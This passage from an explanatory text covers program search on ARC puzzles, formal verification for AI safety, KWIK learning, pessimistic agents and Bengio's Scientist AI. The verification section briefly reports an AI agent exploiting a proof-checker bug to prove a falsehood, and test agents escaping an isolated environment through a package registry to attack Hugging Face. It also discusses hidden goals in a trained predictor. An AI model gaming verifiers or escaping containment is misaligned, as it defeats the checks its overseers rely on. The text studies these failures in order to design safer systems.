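*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) applies MDL to ARC by breaking grids down into patterns. A ten-by-ten grid with ten possible colors takes about 332 bits to describe cell by cell. If the grid shows a red rectangle on a black background, it can be described in about 20 bits by giving the two colors and the rectangle's position, height and width. A learner that describes grids this way can also express "move the rectangle down by one" briefly, whereas describing the same move cell by cell takes a long list of changes.

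### Why the search is slow

The 16-symbol language has 4,096 possible strings of three symbols and about 69 billion of nine. A computer that tests a million strings a second would take four thousandths of a second to test every three-symbol string, 19 hours for nine symbols, and about 36,500 years for 15. Grammar rules greatly reduce the number of strings to test by excluding ones such as "* * if", but the number that remain still grows exponentially with length.

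Some candidates also run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. To get around this, the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed in 1973 running all the programs in parallel and giving each a 2^−L share of the time, where L is its length in bits. A program that halts then finishes after roughly 2^L times its own running time, so each additional 4-bit symbol makes the wait 16 times longer.

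This is the main reason that program search did not displace curve fitting decades ago. Gradient descent can adjust billions of parameters together because it calculates which way to move each one. In a plain search through programs, a failed candidate provides very little information beyond the fact that it failed. Most research on program induction aims to get more information from failed candidates, make the right program shorter, or try the most likely candidates first.

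### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, takes the first of these routes. It searches for if-then rules like those in rule engines. The learner receives background facts, some statements that the rules should imply and some that they should not. To learn a definition of "ancestor" in the family from the previous section, it receives the three parent links from Ada down to Dan as background facts. The rules should imply that Ada is an ancestor of Ben, Cleo and Dan, but not that Dan is an ancestor of Ada.

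The candidate "everyone is an ancestor of everyone" is too general because it makes Dan an ancestor of Ada. Any more general candidate would make the same mistake, so the learner can discard all of those without testing them. The candidate "X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y" is too specific because it misses Cleo and Dan, and adding conditions could never make it include them. Popper, a system that Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published in 2021, uses both kinds of pruning, so each failure removes a whole region of the search space.

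Among the definitions that fit all the statements, one lists three rules, for parents, grandparents and great-grandparents. Another is the recursive pair from the previous section, in which parents are ancestors and so are parents of ancestors. If we count every mention of a relation, including the one each rule defines, the list has nine and the recursive pair has five. Choosing the shorter definition therefore gives the one that works for any number of generations.

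That result depends on having Dan among the examples. Without him, the learner needs rules only for parents and grandparents, and both definitions mention five relations. Since both would also match the examples, the learner would have no basis for choosing the definition that extrapolates to a thousand generations over the one that stops working at the third.

### DreamCoder's growing library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, shortens the programs it has to find by adding to the language they are written in. It starts with a few primitives and a large set of tasks, then repeats three stages. In the first, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, using a neural network to guide which primitives it tries. In the second, it adds fragments that recur in the solutions to its library as new primitives whenever that reduces the total description length. In the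 third, it runs random programs generated from the library to create practice problems with known solutions, and trains the network on those.

Suppose ten solutions all contain the same nine-symbol fragment. Writing it out each time takes 360 bits in total. Storing it once in a library under a new symbol takes roughly 78 bits, including the definition and the ten uses. A later program that needs the fragment can then use one symbol instead of nine, which shortens a blind search by a factor of about four billion.

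On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder first built a function that filters a list, then used it to define functions for the largest element and, after that, the nth largest. This let it sort a list with a short program that takes the nth largest element for each n in turn. The same program written in the original primitives would be far too long for blind search to find. On other tasks, DreamCoder recovered basic laws of physics, including Newton's and Coulomb's.

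The idea is much older than DreamCoder. In *Foundations of Probability Theory for AI*, a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, Ray Solomonoff proposed compressing a machine's record of solved problems after each new success. He argued that this would speed up later searches and turn "a collection of disconnected problem solving techniques" into a unified system. A library reflects the tasks it came from, so the language in which DreamCoder measures simplicity comes partly from data. The library makes programs for similar tasks shorter, but every added symbol slightly slows the search for all other programs.

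### AlexNot, a test without neural networks

Case and Danger built AlexNot to test how far program search can get without a neural network to guide it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes the system, and the paper's title lists the three parts of the design. AlexNot scores each candidate program by how well it compresses the examples, a measure that combines the program's errors with its complexity. It finds candidates by evolutionary search, using hand-written pattern-matchers to steer towards promising changes.

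The pattern-matchers cover what psychologists call core knowledge, the concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting, and same versus different. ARC's designers restricted the hidden rules to these concepts to make the puzzles fair. Case and Danger could therefore supply the concepts in advance, but not the rules, since no two puzzles have the same one. As with Hooke's law and the spring, the system generalizes partly because the people who built it knew what kind of rule to expect.

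AlexNot returns a range of programs with approximate probabilities, as well as a single best one. If two programs have similar probabilities but produce different grids, users have some indication that the examples have not settled the answer. Users can also read each program to check what rule it applies.

AlexNot was tested on ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of the benchmark, from which the designers had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public evaluation set, the equivalent of 16 puzzles out of 120. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. At that rate, the 240 hidden puzzles used to rank contest entries would take two hours of processor time and cost less than a cent in total. AlexNot finishes them in under five minutes by working in parallel on the contest's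 hardware.

Case and Danger describe the score as on par with the top three contest entries of 2025. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, lists those entries at 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 percent, at $0.20 per puzzle, which makes AlexNot more than 5,000 times cheaper. But the contest entries were scored on private puzzles that no entrant had seen, while AlexNot was scored on public ones. Developers can study the public puzzles while they choose primitives and write pattern-matchers, and so can fit a system to those puzzles by hand without any training. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that one language model scored about 13 percent on the public tasks of the benchmark's third edition and 8 percent on the hidden ones. AlexNot's score therefore shows that a purely symbolic system can solve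 some of these puzzles very cheaply, but it doesn't show where AlexNot would have ranked in 2025.

Case and Danger paired AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53 percent. This result is better evidence because it comes from the contest leaderboard. NVARC won with 24.0 percent, though possibly on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough measure of AlexNot's contribution. If AlexNot did raise the score, it must have solved puzzles that NVARC got wrong. Case and Danger conclude that the combination beats either part, and say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

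They also built a version called AlexNot-ODE, which looks for differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements over time. These experiments are more relevant to extrapolation than grid puzzles are, because an equation can be used to predict values long after the last measurement.

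Suppose a cup of coffee starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C and cools to 62.5°C in ten minutes. A straight line through those two measurements predicts −20°C after 40 minutes. Newton's law of cooling, in which the rate of cooling is proportional to the difference from room temperature, predicts 29.5°C. A learner that finds this law has the correct form of the cooling curve, even beyond the measured times, and needs the measurements only to set the constants. Those constants are still fitted, so noise in the data will make them slightly wrong. The law also stops applying if someone puts the cup on a hotplate.

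### Letting a trained network guide the search

Most current systems that search for programs use a trained network to decide which programs to try first. If a computer tries candidates from most to least probable, it reaches a program with probability p within the first 1/p attempts, because at most 1/p programs can be that probable. For a program of 15 symbols, a blind search gives each symbol a probability of 1/16 and may need 2⁶⁰ attempts, which would take the 36,500 years calculated above. If a network gives the right symbol a probability of 1/2 at each step, the search needs at most 2¹⁵ (32,768) attempts, which take about a thirtieth of a second.

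In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020) trained a network to propose an explicit system of rules from a few examples, instead of predicting outputs directly. Language models now write such rules as general-purpose code. In the system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), several copies of a language model independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further stage inspects and revises their answers. Zeng and colleagues have language models write the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan their moves.

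Such systems can also recover some of the efficiency of inductive logic programming. When a candidate program fails, the language model usually gets no feedback except that the output was wrong. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* describes a method that runs each candidate in Prolog, a logic programming language, and records the chain of goals and subgoals that led to the output. The language model can then search this record for the faulty step and revise it.

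The guide is itself a function fitted to data, and on an unfamiliar puzzle it may assign the right program a very low probability. Suppose it gives three of the right symbols in the 15-symbol program a probability of 1/1,000 each instead of 1/2. The search may then need about four trillion attempts, which would take 47 days at a million attempts per second. In practice, the search would run out of time long before that or stop at another program that happens to fit the examples.

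Chollet accepts this dependence. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, argued for combining the two methods in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). In Turing Post's summary of Chollet's view, deep learning would recognize patterns and narrow the search, and program synthesis would contribute reasoning and abstraction. In January 2025 the two founded a company, Ndea, to pursue this. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* reports that they compared program synthesis to deep learning in 2012, and that Chollet gave the company "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough. The announcement described a direction but included no algorithm or results.

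Chollet's lab has since introduced the term "symbolic descent" for a more radical idea. According to Envisioning's entry on *symbolic descent*, the aim is to replace fitted parameters with the shortest programs that capture the structure of the data. The name recalls gradient descent, which cannot do this directly because it relies on small changes, and programs change in discrete steps. For the examples (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), the candidate "x * 3" has a squared error of 30. Changing the 3 to a 2 brings the error to zero. Changing the * to a < gives "x < 3", which yields only 1 for true and 0 for false, and the error rises to 110. No operator lies halfway between * and <, so there is no slope to follow from one to the other. Symbolic descent would need some other way to tell which changes lead towards the right program, even when the first of several necessary changes increases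 the error.

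## Proving that a system is safe instead of training it to behave

Someone who writes rules or finds a program by search still has to decide whether the result is safe to run. Most developers rely on testing, but tests only sample a program's behavior, much as training examples only sample a function. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that the program can never do certain things. Engineers already use it for some aircraft controllers, chip designs and operating systems, and a group of AI researchers wants to extend it to AI.

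### The case for proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. That suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. If other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, the estimate may no longer hold. A proof covers every input that satisfies its stated assumptions, including inputs no one has tried.

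Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe the difference in terms of logic. An attacker can show that a program is unsafe (a Σ₁ statement) by finding one input that breaks it. To show that the program is safe (a Π₁ statement), a defender has to prove that no input breaks it, because passing tests isn't enough unless they cover every input.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. They build on George Necula's 1998 proposal for proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. They imagine chips, drones and DNA synthesizers that operate only if given such a proof.

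An AI that nobody trusts could write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only 300 lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People have verified entire operating-system kernels, such as seL4, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over that work, and AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs.

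### Proving that a tank never overflows

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. A controller for a water tank is a simple example of how these parts fit together.

- **World model.** The tank can hold 100 liters and starts with 50. Once a minute the controller reads a level sensor, which is off by at most 2 liters, and then opens or closes an inlet valve. An open valve lets in at most 6 liters a minute and a closed one lets in nothing. Water flows out at any rate, but it enters only through the valve.
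- **Specification.** The level never exceeds 100 liters.
- **Controller.** It opens the valve if the reading is below 90, and closes it otherwise.

The usual way to prove such a claim is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is that the level is at most 98 liters:

1. The tank starts with 50 liters, so the invariant is true at the start.
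2. If the reading is below 90, the actual level is below 92. An open valve adds at most 6 liters before the next reading, so the level stays below 98.
3. If the reading is 90 or more, the valve is closed and the level cannot rise.

The verifier checks each of these steps and the conclusion that a tank that starts with at most 98 liters never exceeds 100. The argument covers every pattern of outflow and sensor error, for any number of minutes, so the verifier doesn't have to check them one at a time.

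In larger systems each part can be stronger or weaker. A world model may be a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, a causal model that human experts have fully checked, or a description that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues don't consider the uninterpretable simulator good enough for a strong guarantee. They accept guarantees that are less than certain, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple has pursued the idea through the Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

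### Shields and distilled code

The proof about the tank uses only one fact about the controller, that it closes the valve at readings of 90 or more. If engineers replace the controller with a neural network that is also trained to save electricity, they can keep the guarantee by adding a shield. This is a small program between the network and the valve that blocks any command to open the valve at those readings. The tank then cannot overflow whatever the network does, even on inputs far from its training data. This is probably the clearest case of a design that limits the harm from an extrapolation failure without preventing the failure itself.

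*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) contrasts shields with training penalties, which encourage a network to comply but let it break a rule when other rewards outweigh the penalty. A shield can also operate during training, so that the network doesn't learn about danger by trial and error. A shield's guarantee still depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. The tank needs a sensor accurate to within 2 liters. A car that must stop for pedestrians needs a pedestrian detector, which in practice is another fitted function. A shield also blocks only the actions that pass through it, so somebody has to establish that no action can bypass it.

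Tegmark and Omohundro would rather remove the neural network from the finished system. They propose letting a network learn a skill, distilling the skill into readable code, and proving that the code meets a specification. They think the advantage of neural networks is in learning, because gradient descent doesn't work on programs. Once a network has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

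A language model could write the code directly, as scientists write down the laws of motion without knowing how their brains predict a falling ball. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this might require an AI as capable as the ones it is meant to help control. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the algorithm from the network's parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest practicing on problems with known answers, such as training a network to sort lists and then trying to recover the sorting method.

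Distillation removes extrapolation failures only where people can already specify the right answer. Sorting is easy to specify: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody has a comparable specification for recognizing a pedestrian in a photograph. Code that exactly reproduced a network's pedestrian detector might be easier to inspect, but it would make the same mistakes on unfamiliar photographs.

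### Four conditions for a proof to mean safety

Even a proof accepted by a verifier doesn't by itself make the real system safe. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must also hold, and the proof can't establish any of them.

The verifier must be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. Two 2026 releases of Lean, a widely used proof checker, together fixed four soundness bugs. An OpenAI agent had used one of these bugs to prove a falsehood in two ways.

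The underlying theory must be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that an unsafe program is safe. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory strong enough for this work can prove its own consistency. Consistency is still the least worrying of the four conditions, since every proof in the theory relies on it and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

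The definitions in the specification must express what people meant. If the specification says only that the tank must not overflow, a controller that never opens the valve satisfies it but leaves the users without water. Adding a requirement to supply water is easy, but it is much harder to define "harmful" for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a measurable substitute for harm can match human judgment in ordinary situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes for the substitute.

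A trained component can also learn the wrong meaning for a term in the specification. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same action, the network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still obey the rule. The error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but must still stop for people. As with the coin in CoinRun, two concepts led to the same behavior throughout training.

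The fourth condition concerns what Kang and Kim call the schema, which connects the model to the deployed system. In their example, from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents got out through a package registry, a server that supplies software. The tests of the environment had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other machines. Nobody had proved that the environment was secure, but even a valid proof would not have prevented the escape if it had used the same description of the registry.

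Rain falling into an open tank would undermine the proof about the valve in the same way. The conclusion is right in every situation the model covers but can be wrong in one it leaves out. This is very close to an extrapolation failure, except that the limits of what the model covers are written down.

### Where verified software has failed

Verified software has been in use long enough to show how often these conditions fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

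| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and users | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Protocols that the developers had proved correct | 0 |

Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old. If the prover crashed, one of IronFleet's tools could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's specification also failed to require that the server carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove that guarantee from the program, and it still passed. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

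The zero in the last row is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement and the researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in them. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, 12 were in the protocols. Those systems were larger and had far more users, so the totals are not comparable. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) notes that none of the three verification projects reported errors in the original protocols. The proofs may have guarded more against mistakes in coding the protocols than in designing them.

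Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, show a similar pattern. Csmith generates random C programs so that testers can look for cases where compilers disagree. Its developers reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct.

Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal model of a processor left out a 16-bit limit on the size of a number, although the next program in the chain caught the resulting errors. Csmith also found a handful of crashes. But it found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages, while it did find them in the same stages of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after CompCert's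 main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no wrong-code bugs in the development version.

These proofs provided the promised guarantees as long as their assumptions held. The failures involving the missing 16-bit limit and the unreliable network both came from inaccurate models, in places where an engineer could have known to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the connecting code, the specifications and the tools, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But both studies concern software with a fairly clear specification, so they are weak evidence about systems that have to deal with people.

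### Safe programs that no fixed system can certify

Several theorems limit what verifiers can do even when all four conditions hold. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a hypothetical gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. The gatekeeper may certify a program only on evidence that a machine can check. Suppose a program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any.

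If such evidence existed, the program would find it and act, and the gatekeeper would have certified an unsafe program. A gatekeeper that never certifies unsafe programs therefore cannot certify this one. The program then searches forever without acting, so it is safe. It consists of little more than a copy of the gatekeeper's rules, so any sound set of rules n bits long fails to certify some safe program about n bits long. Adding a special rule for that program creates a longer set of rules, which fails to certify another safe program.

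The question can be answered if there is a time limit, but Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is never wrong must take about as long as the program would take to run.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues less convincingly for a similar conclusion. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no sound formal system can prove that any particular record both complies with a policy and has complexity greater than n. He infers that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant records above some complexity.

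Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a consistent formal system cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above some fixed bound. This theorem concerns proofs about complexity itself, so it places no limit on proofs of compliance. For example, a policy might require a valve to be closed at readings of 90 or more. Adding a million random digits to the record of a reading and a command makes the record very complex, but a verifier can still check compliance by comparing the reading with the command.

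Pérez-Acle's theorem is sound, but builders can fairly reply that they only have to certify the programs they deploy, not every safe program. His own results support this, since a gatekeeper can work if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse, even if the list leaves out other safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, already works this way. Kang and Kim likewise stress that undecidability rules out a single procedure for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. They recommend designing a system together with its proof instead of trying to prove it safe afterwards.

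The drawback of this reply is that a conservative list also excludes useful programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe models are lost with a very crude list, which admits only models in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. The list admitted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. Better lists would exclude fewer safe models, but the theorems do not show whether any provably safe program can do what a large language model does. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

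They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. This is correct in principle for a computer with finite memory, since a proof could check every possible state. But 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof can exist without anyone being able to find it, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

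### Where the world model comes from

The more serious objection is that somebody has to infer the world model from observation. The valve's limit of 6 liters a minute, for example, comes from the manufacturer's measurements of similar valves. If a neural network learns the model instead, the proof depends on a fitted function, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. They also accept that people may be unable to write accurate models by hand for economies, ecosystems or human users. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that even a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

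Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. That answer is reasonable for machinery. But they concede that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

They propose to answer the wider objection by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute for the tank, the guarantee is 99.86 percent for a day but only about 59 percent for a year. The value of ε also needs evidence, and past experience with tanks supports it only if future conditions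 are similar.

A model can also avoid predicting things that are hard to predict. The model of the tank allows any rate of outflow, so the proof doesn't depend on when people use water. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior the same way, by proving safety for a set of possible behaviors. As that set grows, fewer actions can be proved safe. For example, a car could hardly move if it had to allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment.

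They also argue that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which it couldn't do unless accurate world models were possible. But this shows at most that an AI could have such a model. People would still need one in a form they could check, and an AI can cause an accident without an accurate model of anything.

Advocates of safety proofs have a good reply, their best, which is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can read and dispute them. There may also be fewer assumptions to get right, since a description of an environment can be much simpler than skilled behavior in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for winning. This is persuasive for chess and much of engineering, but less so for a society, which has no rulebook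 to copy. The reply also concedes that safety depends on assumptions about the world, so applying a proof there still involves extrapolation, even though the proof itself does not.

A computer can also monitor whether explicit assumptions hold. In the tank, the level can rise by at most 6 liters in a minute, and sensor errors can add at most 4 to the apparent rise. A jump of more than 10 liters between readings therefore means the model is wrong, and a backup system can take over. Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup to bring the system to a safe state, because just switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. Rain adding one liter a minute would not trigger this alarm, but a monitor that tracked the level over a longer period might detect it.

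Engineers could instead include the rain in the model. If up to one liter a minute can fall in while the outflow is zero, no valve controller can be proved safe, because the level can keep rising with the valve closed. The engineers learn from the failed proof that they need an overflow pipe, but only because somebody thought of rain. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore like a learner to keep many world models at once, weighted by how well each explains the data, so that a proof doesn't depend on a single description being right. They note that calculating this exactly usually takes too much computation to be practical.

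## Keeping every hypothesis and declining to answer when they disagree

A learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the data and compare their answers to a question. If the answers are all the same, the learner can give that answer without knowing which hypothesis is true. If they differ, it can decline to answer instead of choosing one.

Suppose a learner keeps only two hypotheses, the line and the curve from the first section, and its answers must be accurate to within 0.01. At x = 2.5 the two agree to within 0.004, so it answers. At x = 10 they give 10 and 40.24, so it declines. It answers everywhere from about −0.25 to 4.25 and declines elsewhere. If someone then measures y at x = 10 and gets 10, the learner discards the curve and can answer at any x.

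### A limit on refusals

A learner that always declined would never be wrong, so a useful definition has to limit refusals as well as errors. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave one, usually shortened to KWIK. An adversary picks the true function from a hypothesis class that the learner knows, then presents inputs one at a time. The learner must either answer or say "I don't know", and after a refusal it sees the right answer, sometimes with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

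- Every answer it gives must be within ε of the truth. A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- The number of refusals must stay within a fixed bound, which should ideally grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that new inputs come from the training distribution. KWIK drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose whichever input is most likely to make the learner err.

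The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits what it has seen and declines to answer only when two of them disagree. If the class H is finite and the answers it learns from are noise-free, it declines at most |H| − 1 times. Each time it declines, the right answer contradicts at least one of the remaining hypotheses and removes it, so after |H| − 1 refusals only the true one can remain.

In an example from Li and colleagues, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With ten regulars there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the learner declines at most 89 times, although 1,024 groups of regulars could turn up. The learner has to decline more often when outcomes are noisy. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence,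 their method needs 185 refusals.

A KWIK learner can make predictions for inputs that aren't close to its data. In another example, each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2 whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between the other two. The observations don't determine the cost of a road with (0, 0, 1). Ordinary regression could settle on a weight of 1 for every feature, which fits both observations. A planner using those weights would estimate the cost of the best route at 14 instead of 12, so it would keep taking a route that costs 13. A planner that can identify which cost is undetermined can try that road and observe its cost.

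### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the idea to an agent that acts. The agent starts with a prior probability for each of many world models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes what happens. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps the most probable world models until together they cover more than a share β of the total probability, such as 95 percent.
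2. It finds the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst of those models.
3. It estimates how well a mentor, who may be a human, would do from here. If the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if even the best plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with β close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Designers don't need to be able to describe the event, but a computer must be able to recognize it within certain limits on time and memory.

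The proof relies on a rival hypothesis that works much like the curve. This hypothesis is a copy of the true world model, except that the reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models predict every observation equally well, so no amount of data makes the copy less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

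The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise w, so a lower β would be enough.

Cohen and Hutter show that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time. But they give no bound on how long this takes. The theorem also covers any unprecedented event, so the design discourages beneficial ones, such as the first cure for a disease, as much as catastrophes.

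### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed version so far.

Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. The ideal answer is a Bayesian average over all causal models of the world, with a prior that favors short descriptions. When the leading models disagree, the average is an intermediate probability, and a pair of thresholds turns it into "unknown" instead of "true" or "false". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a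 system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it expresses high confidence.

The system can also withhold an answer because releasing it would be dangerous, whether or not the data settle the question. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

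A Bayesian learner also makes predictions when its hypotheses disagree. If its prior makes the line a million times as probable as the curve, it will be almost certain that y is below 11 at x = 10. That confidence comes entirely from the prior, not from the five points. Cohen and Hutter's agent likewise ignores the curve if models more probable than the curve already cover the share β. Both designs therefore extrapolate, and both depend on the designers choosing a good inductive bias.

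Much of Scientist AI would still consist of trained networks:

| Part | What it does | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Separates established facts from records of what somebody claimed | Automated, but so far only a list of requirements |
| Predictor | Estimates the probability of a statement | Trained neural network |
| Explainer | Proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate | Trained generative model |
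| Scaffold | Decides what to ask and what to release | Ordinary code |
| Guardrail | Estimates the harm an answer or action could do | The Predictor again, with a threshold |

So the answers still come from a fitted function, though its target is unusual. Bengio and colleagues describe a network's quick, single-pass answers as potentially "brittle out of distribution", and they add the Explainer partly to make up for this.

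They also prove that, with enough training, overconfident answers become vanishingly rare among the questions users ask. An answer counts as overconfident if, say, the Predictor gives a probability above 95 percent when the exact Bayesian answer is below 90 percent. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the exact answer on the questions users ask, and an extrapolation failure is a case where it hasn't.

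Bengio and colleagues reply that the data and the prior already determine the exact answer, so getting closer to it takes more computation, not more data. This is an advantage, because developers could keep training the network on new questions without making new observations. But they cannot train it on every question, so they rely on it to generalize to the rest.

Their main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training gives the Predictor hidden goals. It bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor by multiplying two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both are small, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training does not reward. The theorem does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation,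 which would include most extrapolation failures.

The design remains largely theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its formal argument rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. An 80,000 Hours interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. It also mentions critics who expect the approach to be less solid in practice and to arrive too late to matter.

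### Which distant questions the data settle

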